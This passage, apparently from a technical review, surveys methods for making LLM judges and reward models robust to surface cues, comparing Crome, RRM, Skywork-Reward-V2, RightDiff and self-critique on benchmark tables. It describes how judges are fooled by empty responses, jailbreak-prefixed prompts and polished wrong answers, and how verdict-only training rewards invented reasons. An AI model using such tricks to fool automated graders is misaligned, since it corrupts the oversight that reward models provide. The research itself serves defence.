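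| | With OffsetBias | 27.7 | 78.4 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| | With Zhou and colleagues' examples | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |
| Reasoning judge, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| | With OffsetBias | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 51.4 |
| | With Zhou and colleagues' examples | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |

The new examples cut the reward models' bias sensitivity rates by about two-thirds and the reasoning judge's by about half. The reasoning judge gives the cleaner comparison because only its data changed. For the reward models, Zhou and colleagues changed both the loss and the data, so the two effects can't be separated. The data probably accounts for most of the reduction, since InfoNCE itself doesn't penalize polish.

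OffsetBias lowered the reward models' rates by less than 4 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't model the different kinds of bias separately. But the comparison also favours their method, because they trained on the same list of cues they tested. OffsetBias may be a better guide to how much crossed pairs help with cues the developer hasn't planned for.

The training lowered JudgeBench accuracy by 2.6 to 4.0 points for all three judges, and slightly lowered accuracy on the original pairs. On RM-Bench, the reward models gained 1.5 and 2.8 points, while the reasoning judge lost 2.5.

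The trained judges may also have over-corrected. A judge that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate with and without them, but the two accuracy columns show that all three trained judges did 5 to 6.5 points better with the cue. Most of the tests put the cue on the weaker answer, as the training examples had, so the judges may have learned to treat it as a sign of a wrong answer. Another possible reason is that Gemini's filtering left easier altered pairs. The bias sensitivity rate can't settle this because it counts only right verdicts that become wrong.

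Statements of identity are a partial exception. In training, GPT-4o wrote them into wrong answers, but in the tests a statement such as "I am a woman" precedes the better answer. A judge that learned to distrust these statements would do worse on those tests, and a rate averaged over all the cues could hide the drop.

### Adding ties: RRM and Crome

RRM, a method for training robust reward models, also dates from 2024. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, one kind of training pair combines a relevant answer with an answer to a different question, and the relevant one is labelled better. For example, if the question is about boiling water, a plain answer to it would be labelled better than a polished answer about renewing a passport. Such pairs teach a judge that polish can't make up for irrelevance, but they can't teach it to reject a polished answer that is relevant and false.

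Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome, uses pairs of answers that differ in one quality, and pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which are labeled as ties. They started with preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained each model for one pass through the data. Some of their judges are ordinary reward models that score each answer separately. Others read both answers and output only "A" or "B". The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

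| Base model | Kind of judge | Ordinary data | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reward model | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome's headline gain of 5.3 points over RRM (5.4 in the first version of the paper) is for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B judge. The reward model built on the same base gained 2.0 points, mostly from safety questions, where it gained 10.9, while it lost 3.3 on a set of hard chat questions. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome led RRM by 1.6 points overall but scored lower on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

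More training data doesn't explain Crome's advantage over RRM. Giving RRM 50% more data left its RewardBench accuracy at about 82.5%, while Crome reached about 86% with a third less data. The extra pairs were also cheap. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that having Gemini write about 600,000 answers cost $120, compared with $300 for a training run.

Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge transferred from Gemini. Crome raised the pairwise judge's safety accuracy from 77.5% to 87.1%, close to Gemini's 86.3%. But this transfer can't explain all of the gain, because Crome's overall accuracy was about 3 points higher than Gemini's.

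### Whether Crome can do without a list of cues

Srivastava and colleagues say that Crome can protect a judge even against cues nobody has listed. Their main evidence comes from reWordBench, which alters RewardBench in ways meant to leave the right verdict the same, such as adding typos or stray quotation marks, or paraphrasing the text. The reWordBench data weren't public, so the team rebuilt the benchmark from its description.

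Crome's pairwise Gemma-2-9B judge beat RRM on 21 of 23 changes, and its average lead across all 23 was 9.1 points. Four of the changes add a jailbreak prompt, text designed to make a model drop its safety rules, before a harmful request. Crome led by 28 to 51 points on three of these and by about 2 points on the fourth. Without these four, its average lead is about 4 points.

Crome's one large failure was on a test that appended the wrong program to the right one and the right program to the wrong one, where it did 31 points worse than RRM. The appended code never runs, so the correct verdict doesn't change. Crome was trained to look closely at content, and it may have given credit or blame for code that had no effect.

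Few of these changes resemble persuasion, though a test of length comes closer. In 761 RewardBench pairs, the right answer was at least 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the wrong one. Crome chose correctly in 83.2% of these pairs, versus 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the judge trained on ordinary data. But length isn't really an unlisted cue, since conciseness is one of the qualities Gemini edits. The pairs may also include many brief refusals of harmful requests, where Crome's strength on safety would help.

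The tie pairs are supposed to teach the judge to ignore cues. To test them, Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of the judge on different kinds of tie pair. The table shows how many percentage points each version was ahead of RRM.

| Training pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Substance pairs only | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| With ties on unrelated questions (standard Crome) | +5.4 | +8.1 |
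| With paraphrases as ties | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| With ties made by matching the content | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| With unrelated-question and content-matched ties | +4.6 | +11.3 |

Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of tie did better than substance pairs alone, but in their figures only the last combination did so on both benchmarks. Ties on unrelated questions helped on RewardBench almost entirely through the hard chat questions, and on reWordBench they gave a slightly lower score than training without ties. This fits the concern that ties between two useless answers don't teach a judge to ignore polish in useful ones. The content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, even though the matching was imperfect.

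In another check, the team replaced the list of qualities with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, and accuracy fell well below Crome's. If the rest of the procedure stayed the same, this change trained the judge to reward those features, so lower accuracy is expected. The check doesn't compare Crome with training on tie pairs built from a list of cues to ignore.

Crome doesn't need a list of cues to build its pairs, but it's less clear that the resulting judge ignores cues nobody has listed, because none of these tests makes a wrong answer warmer, more confident or more flattering. In the first version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues called generalisation to entirely new kinds of cue an empirical question.

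Researchers have also looked for other ways to separate substance from surface cues. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of cues, such as RRM, from those that strengthen the influence of substance, such as Crome, though Crome's tie pairs are also meant to weaken the influence of cues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides the model's internal representation of an answer into causal and non-causal parts. In one test, chosen and rejected answers each had a 30% chance of including a sycophantic opening. The new model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 on unfamiliar data, compared with 11.4 and 5.8 for a standard reward model.

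### Better ordinary data instead

Some of the benefit of matched pairs may come from making up for poor ordinary data. Srivastava and colleagues repeated their experiment with 20,000 questions from the Skywork collection in place of UltraFeedback. The judge trained only on ordinary pairs scored 76.4% on reWordBench, up from 60.0% with UltraFeedback, a larger gain than the 13 points Crome had added on UltraFeedback. Crome still raised the Skywork score to 81.6%, but its lead over RRM was only 1.9 points.

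*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) took this approach much further. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels by using search engines and having language models run code. The team then tested a reward model, trained on the data so far, against the human labels and used the results to choose what to label next. For each pair the model got wrong, they looked up as many as eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each pair it got right, they looked up 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* was the probability it gave the correct verdict, so a confident correct verdict added only one pair. Several language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

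The first stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models checked the remaining data for consistency, and language models relabelled doubtful pairs without further human work. The team then trained eight reward models with the ordinary preference loss.

The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Zhou and colleagues tested each had a bias sensitivity rate of 11.4%, compared with 20.6% for an earlier Skywork model. These rates are close to the 12.2% and 9.3% that Zhou and colleagues reached by training on the tested cues. The version trained on curated data and built on Qwen3-8B also did better on hard questions, scoring 73.4% on JudgeBench, while Zhou and colleagues' training lowered their models' scores to below 60%. The base models differ, so the data may not explain all of this gap. The curated data also contained crossed pairs, because the human checking began with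 the Skywork collection that includes OffsetBias.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the loss or the model's design gave no consistent benefit. Among reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, the original Skywork model had the best average over seven benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

Few developers can curate 26 million pairs, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models still had some faults after training on that many. Attractive formatting overturned 20% to 22% of their correct verdicts, and statements about gender or race overturned 15% to 21%. A natural next step would be to add a small set of tie pairs aimed at those cues, though it would need the same checks for over-correction.

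Developers can also change the weight of each existing training pair. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how giving more weight to each pair would change a reward model's loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench. It then chooses weights that should lower the loss on hard comparisons while raising it on easy ones, and retrains the model. With Gemma 2 9B and the Skywork data, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%.

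Accuracy on normal comparisons, where style gives no help, fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising substance. The method used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so its gain there is weak evidence of how it handles other cues. On RewardBench 2, which it hadn't used to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

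## Training judges that write out their reasoning

A reasoning judge's written assessment lets a developer see whether the judge checked an answer's content or was swayed by its formatting. This helps only if the assessment is sound, and the usual training methods don't check that. Developers train these judges to imitate good assessments, reward them for correct verdicts, or do one after the other, as Zhou and colleagues did.

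### Imitating good assessments

A judge can learn to imitate assessments written by people, a stronger model or the judge itself. To produce its own training examples, the judge writes several assessments of a labeled pair of answers, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the label.

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Con-J, an early example of a judge that learns from its own assessments. They noticed that "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be right for one pair of answers, while the same sentence with the numbers swapped is right for another. A judge that imitates both may learn little more than their shared wording. Con-J is therefore trained, using direct preference optimization, on two opposed assessments of the same pair, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. On text-writing tasks it chose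 correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a reward model trained on the same data. On mathematics and code, their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

When all of the judge's attempts favoured the same answer, Ye and colleagues told it which answer to prefer and had it write a matching assessment. This supplies the missing contrast between assessments, but the judge also practises defending a verdict it was given.

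*Self-Taught Evaluators*, another method from 2024, used no outside labels. As Zangooei and colleagues summarise it, a model writes pairs of answers in which one is deliberately worse, and the judge trains on those of its own assessments that pick the answer meant to be better. The retrained judge then repeats the process.

Zangooei and colleagues' own judge passes or fails one answer at a time on a single criterion. They trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria, using labelled single answers and the audited contrasting pairs described earlier. Every training example has an assessment before the verdict. For single answers, they used two of the model's own assessments that reached the right verdict, and turned to DeepSeek-R1 only when the model couldn't produce one.

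The table gives macro-F1, which is the F1 score for passes and the F1 score for fails, averaged.

| Criterion | Untrained | Single answers only | Pairs only | Two models merged | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Unsafe content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
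| Correct use of a software tool | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Training on pairs of answers alone hardly helped. A judge can learn which of two answers is safer without learning how safe an answer must be to pass. But adding pairs to single answers in the training data raised the average score from 87.9 to 90.4.

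Earlier work on the judge Prometheus 2 found that training one model on single answers and another on pairs, then merging them by averaging their weights, worked better than training one model on both. In Zangooei and colleagues' experiments, merging did worse than training on single answers alone. Their explanation is that merging moves every weight the same fraction of the way towards the pairs model, including weights that hardly matter for judging pairs. Training one model on both lets each kind of data have the most effect on the weights that matter most to it.

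Suppose training on single answers alone would set two weights to 0, and training on pairs alone would set both to 1. Suppose also that the first weight affects the single-answer loss nine times as much as the pair loss, and the second does the reverse. Merging the two models evenly sets both weights to 0.5. Joint training on an even mixture minimises the sum of the two losses, so it sets the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, each closer to the value that suits the loss it affects more. The pairs in Prometheus 2 also came from a separate dataset, so the two models' random errors were less alike and averaging could cancel more of them. These differences plausibly explain why the two studies disagree, but the experiment measured only the scores, not how much each weight mattered.

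The comparison with single answers did not keep the amount of training equal. The combined sets had 13,156 examples across the six criteria, against 6,872 for single answers alone, and training made four passes over the data in both cases. Some of the 2.5-point gain may therefore come from nearly twice as many training steps. A fairer control would add the newly written answers as single labelled examples, without pairing them. Each condition also had only one training run, and the gain on unsafe content was no larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same model.

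The six criteria do not include persuasiveness, and none of the tests adds warmth or confidence to a wrong answer. The result is evidence that contrasts can help a judge identify more precisely what a criterion covers, but the tests don't show whether contrasts also make the judge less easily swayed by tone.

### Answers with nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges would accept responses with no substance, such as "Thought process:", "Solution" or a lone colon. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a response, and had only to decide whether the response matched the reference. Across ten such responses and five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these empty responses 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

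Their remedy, Master-RM, is fine-tuned to answer only yes or no. They added 20,000 responses to an existing set of 160,000 labelled ones. To make the new responses, they had GPT-4o-mini write answers and kept only the first sentence of each, typically a statement that "to solve the problem, we need to find" something. All 20,000 are labelled "no".

The 7B version of Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. The same base model trained on only the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case, and the base model without either kind of training accepted 12.6% on average. The original labelled examples therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and adding the truncated answers eliminated most of the remaining false acceptances. The judge's agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.90, against 0.91 without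 the truncated answers, so adding them didn't make it reject everything.

The test responses did not appear in the training data, and they included punctuation and words in other languages, so the training generalized to new kinds of empty response. A confident wrong answer is harder to judge, because the judge must check its content.

Writing out reasoning was not a reliable defence either. When Zhao and colleagues had untrained Qwen2.5-7B reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, its acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The same change lowered the 72B model's rate from 66.8% to 50.9%. These models are old, but the results are a reason not to assume that writing out reasoning makes a judge careful.

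### Right verdicts with invented reasons

When reinforcement learning rewards verdicts alone, a right one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge write several assessments of the same pair. It compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

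Training makes assessments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of eight assessments are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

Suppose three of the six correct assessments chose the plain answer about boiling water on the grounds that falling pressure lowers the boiling point, and the other three chose it because it was shorter. All six get the same +0.58, so training reinforces the bad reason as much as the good one. A judge that relies on the bad reason will pick the wrong answer when the correct one is longer.

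Reaching the right verdict through bad reasoning is a special danger in judging because there are only two verdicts, and a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where so many answers are possible that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one. In its tests, models hardly ever reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid steps, but they frequently chose the better of two responses for flawed reasons.

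*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the right response. o3 noted that the other response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking whether the advertisements met the limit.

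To measure this, they took the reasons that expert annotators had written for their preferences in HelpSteer3, a public dataset, and had GPT-5 split them into separate points. Each judge listed its five main reasons, and another model matched them one to one with the experts' points. The best of 19 judges recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer than o3, though their verdicts were about equally accurate. Some of the omissions may not be mistakes, since two careful readers can have different good reasons for the same choice.

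Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The judge recovered 21.1% of the experts' points, down from 25.1%, and on a separate creative-writing set 16.8%, down from 23.9%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons about style alone also became much more common. Wang and colleagues observe that checking evidence takes effort and brings no extra reward, so the judge stops doing it and relies on easier cues that predict the label about as well.

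### Rewarding the reasons too

The natural fix is to reward good reasons as well as right verdicts. Wang and colleagues score a judge's list of reasons by average precision. At each position where a reason matches one of the experts' points, they compute the share of reasons so far that match, then add up these shares and divide by the number of expert points. This rewards the judge for listing matching reasons early. With four expert points, matches in first and third place give (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42, while matches in third and fourth place give only 0.21.

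They multiply this score by the reward for the verdict, so the product is zero whenever the verdict is wrong. In the boiling-water group, suppose the three assessments that cite air pressure score 0.8 for their reasons and the three that cite brevity score 0.2. Their advantages become +1.26 and −0.52 respectively, and the two wrong verdicts get −1.11. The judge now learns not to choose an answer because it is short, even when that answer is right.

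Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the judge learned to write verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding both reasons and verdicts raised the share of expert points recovered to 37.2% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. It also raised accuracy on JudgeBench from the 70.0% achieved by training on verdicts alone to 79.1% for a 14B judge, and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30B one. The gains on RM-Bench were smaller, at 3.1 and 2.2 points. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the share of points recovered was 25.3%, barely above the untrained judge's 23.9%, so the better reasoning carried over only weakly.

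Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in *R-Align*. An assessment earns 1 if its verdict is right and a second model finds that it captures the core of a reference explanation. Otherwise it earns 0. In the paper's opening example, someone says their presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers a kind, practical reply to a clinical one, but only because the kind reply has bullet points.

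The table gives the percentage of each judge's right verdicts whose reasons didn't match the reference, on three collections of preference pairs.

| Judge | Rewarded for | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| | Verdicts | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| | Verdicts and reasons | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
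| | Verdicts | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| | Verdicts and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Rewarding verdicts alone clearly damaged the 14B judge's reasons but hardly changed the 8B judge's, so the damage isn't inevitable. Rewarding reasons helped both judges. Most of this would have been missed by looking only at accuracy, because the three versions of the 14B judge scored 74.1%, 75.5% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3.

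Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations for both training and testing. For HelpSteer3 it merged the annotators' reasons, but for the other two collections it wrote a justification from the label alone. It also decided whether the judges' reasons matched the reference explanations. A lower rate therefore partly means that a judge has learned to produce reasons like Gemini's, and Gemini's own rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3, the lowest of any model, deserves little weight.

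A judge could choose an answer for its polish and then write reasons that happen to match the reference. Rewards that only compare the judge's reasons with a reference can't rule this out, so the developer also has to vary the answer's polish and check whether the verdict changes.

### Listing the differences before judging

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to make surface cues visible in the assessment itself. Their method, *RIGHTDIFF*, has the judge work in a fixed order. For the plain, correct answer about boiling water and the polished, wrong one, it would go roughly like this:

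1. List the differences, with a quotation from each answer. One answer has the boiling point falling with altitude and the other has it rising. One opens with praise and closes with an offer of cooking tips.
2. Mark each difference as material or immaterial. The direction of the change is material. The praise and the offer are not.
3. Turn the material differences into criteria that don't give away the winner, such as "states correctly how altitude affects the boiling point".
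4. Compare the answers on each criterion, then weigh the results and choose.

The fourth step still requires knowledge of the physics, but the procedure gives the judge a chance to identify the praise and disregard it.

To teach this, Chen and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, write examples in four separate steps. The larger model wasn't shown which answer people had preferred. When it wrote the criteria, it was given the question and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to favour one answer. The team discarded examples that reached the wrong verdict or contained a quotation that wasn't in the answer. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 50,000 of the remaining examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train this judge on 5,000 pairs that it had got right between two and six times out of eight, because pairs that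 are always right or always wrong give every attempt the same verdict reward.

The reward is again a product:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match score / number of reference points)

The reference points are the material differences and criteria from the larger model's example. Another model scores each match from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four reference points and the judge makes six claims. Only its first four claims count, and each can match only one point. If three of those claims match, with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the second factor is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The reward is 0.6 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

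Chen and colleagues removed these features one at a time. "Wrong reasons" in the table is the percentage of correct verdicts that lacked matching evidence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Wrong reasons | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Rewards added, not multiplied | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
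| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| One claim may match several points | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts nearly doubled the share of wrong reasons. It also raised accuracy on the older RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to length and formatting, so a developer who checked only RewardBench would have thought the training had worked. Adding the rewards for verdicts and reasoning worked less well than multiplying them, because the judge could still earn credit for plausible commentary when its verdict was wrong. When the number of claims was not limited, the judge padded its list to eight differences.

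The full method trains the judge to match this kind of evidence, which makes the fall to 5.1% less impressive. The RM-Bench result is better support for the method because the benchmark has its own labels. On RM-Bench, the full method beat verdict-only training by 4.3 points and imitation by 2.6.

Qwen models wrote the reference evidence that Chen and colleagues call human-verified. For the training examples, they verified it by checking that the final verdict agreed with the human label. If the larger model tends to overlook a kind of error, the judge gets no reward for noticing it.

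RightDiff's ablation is more informative than its ranking against other judges. The claim that it outperforms leading proprietary judges rests on comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The claim that it surpasses all open reward models depends on which ones were included. The comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model and scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, well above RightDiff's 76.1%.

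The instructions also treat style and wording as immaterial unless the user asks for them or the answers are otherwise identical. This works for physics questions, but a judge that followed the rule literally would overlook a curt tone in a reply to someone in distress. A developer would need to rewrite the definition of "material" for emotional support conversations.

### Better criteria for an untrained judge

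Some of the benefit may come from having the right criteria, regardless of which model applies them. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the criteria for a pair of answers, and another uses them to judge.

To make training examples, a large Qwen model analyses each answer on the dimensions relevant to the question, quoting the text. It then compares the analyses of the preferred and rejected answers and writes a few criteria that explain the preference. The team keeps the criteria only if a judge using them reaches the known verdict. It then trains Qwen3-8B to write criteria, using 3,000 pairs prepared this way.

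An untrained Qwen3-8B judge scored 86.1% on RM-Bench with these criteria, 75.0% with criteria from a model trained without the comparison step, and 74.7% with no criteria. The comparison step therefore accounted for nearly all of the 11-point gain on this benchmark. Fine-tuning the judge as well did not raise the score further (85.8%).

However, the criteria writer sees both answers, so it can do some of the judging itself. It was trained on criteria written to explain a known winner, so it may learn to pick a winner first and then write criteria that favour it. RightDiff guards against this by hiding the answers and the label when the training examples are made.

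One published example also contains a rule that could over-correct. The user wanted a summary of a company's website, and the longer answer stopped mid-sentence. One criterion required a complete summary, which was enough to decide the comparison. Another forbade headings and bullet points that the user hadn't requested. Applied widely, that rule would penalize good answers for their formatting. It doesn't seem to have dominated the judge's decisions, because the judge was right in 90.4% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the better answer is the more polished one, and in 81.1% of the hard ones.

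### Learning from annotators' reasons word by word

Multiplying rewards still gives the whole assessment a single number. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use annotators' reasons to correct individual words in the assessment.

In one method, the judge plays two roles. As the student, it receives a question and two answers and writes an assessment. As the teacher, the same model also receives an annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of the preference. At every position in the student's text, each role assigns probabilities to the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one example about a story, the student assigned an 83% probability to naming "originality" as a criterion. The teacher, given an explanation that stressed verifiable details, instead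 spread its probability over words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

The gap between the roles was largest on words that name or define criteria, where it should matter. These words made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the total difference. Hong and colleagues also got better results by skipping the positions where the annotator's reason made the teacher most certain. They suspect that these positions teach the judge to memorise one expression, such as "readability", rather than learn what the annotator cared about. The masked version in the table skips 70% of positions.

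| Test, accuracy of a 30B judge | Rewarded for verdicts | Annotators' reasons | Annotators' reasons, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
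| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

The factuality result is the most relevant to persuasion because the judge has to put accuracy ahead of an otherwise convincing presentation. Written reasons raised the factuality score by about 7 points, and by 8 for a 4B judge with masking. They didn't help in mathematics, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. Without masking, the gains and losses cancelled out. Masking 70% worked best of the four settings the team compared, but they compared them on these same benchmarks, so its advantage may shrink elsewhere. Masking the same share at random, however, brought no gain.

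While preparing HelpSteer3, Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation examples left after filtering were exact copies of training examples. Chen and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 and used its validation examples to test whether RightDiff finds the evidence that people rely on. RightDiff recovered 79.6% of that evidence, compared with 54.1% after training on verdicts alone. Unless Chen and colleagues removed the copies, both figures may partly reflect memorization. The difference between them is more reliable, because both versions were trained on the same pairs.

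## Correcting a judge without retraining it

Developers often can't retrain the judge they use because its owner sells access to the model but keeps the weights private. They can still change the prompt, have the judge check its own verdict, add a second model that comments on the answers, or correct the results statistically. These remedies take little effort, so a fair test on matched pairs would compare the trained judge with the untrained model given a good warning about superficially persuasive answers, as well as with the untrained model given a plain prompt.

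### Warnings and second looks

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues compared two such remedies on seven cues. The first is a warning that names the cue. For the authority cue, the warning says that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may still be right. The second is self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, analyses whether the cue influenced it, then reads the analysis and decides again. The team also tried replacing the judge's analysis with one from a separately trained bias detector.

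The table averages results for Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 examples per cue. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except for order, where they show how often the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

| Cue | No correction | Warning | Self-critique | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confidence | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
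| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Order | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |

Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and cue. The exception was the order cue with gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The warning helped in 13 combinations and hurt in seven, including the formatting cue on all three models, but these drops were all under two points.

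Authority misled the judges more than any other cue, and it was the only cue on which the warning clearly beat self-critique. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78.8% of cases with the plain prompt, 90.6% with the warning and 84.4% after self-critique. Of its 106 original mistakes, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28.

One example shows why. The question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. One answer is that the paper documented a link between vaccination and autism. The other is that there is no link, followed by "not totally sure though". Claude chose the first. In its critique, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but decided it had probably chosen the answer for its relevance rather than its authority, and kept the verdict.

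The critique prompt has the judge check whether the verdict was biased and answer no in ambiguous cases. A judge can therefore identify an answer as false and still approve choosing it. The warning avoids this problem because it tells the judge to discount the citation before choosing. Asking the critic whether the chosen answer is true might close some of the gap, but Yin and colleagues did not test that.

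Claude doesn't seem to have been defending its own verdict. When the team told it that the verdict came from another model, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

Self-critique also worked better when the prompt named the cue. Asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" was enough for order and emotional tone, but it raised accuracy on length only from 94.0% to 94.8%. Naming length in the prompt raised it to 98.6%, and listing all seven cues without saying which one applied raised it to 97.8%. For authority, the list did as well as naming the cue. A list of likely cues is therefore a good option for a developer who isn't sure which one to expect.

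A warning adds only a few sentences to the prompt, so it is the natural first step when the developer can predict the cue. Self-critique needs two more calls to the model, which makes more sense for a few hundred important verdicts than for the millions that training may require. The best method may also depend on the type of judge. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that self-reflection worked especially well for models that reason at length before answering, while adding examples to the prompt worked better for ordinary models on preference tasks.

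These results may not hold for less factual tasks. Yin and colleagues built the authority, confidence and formatting tests from questions with known answers and added the cue only to wrong answers, so these tests can't show whether the warnings make a judge penalize correct answers that have the same cue. The authority warning is an instruction to ignore whether an answer has references, which would be bad advice for grading a literature review. The warning about tone would be just as unsuitable for the message about the mother's stroke.

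### A separate bias detector

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the detector, a small reasoning model that reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis ending in "yes" or "no". If the detector finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again.

To make training examples, the team gave judges two versions of each question, one altered to favour the wrong answer. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A teacher model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the team kept those that reached the correct label. The detector learned from about 1,670 of these analyses, which covered biases related to length, order, majority opinion and emotional tone.

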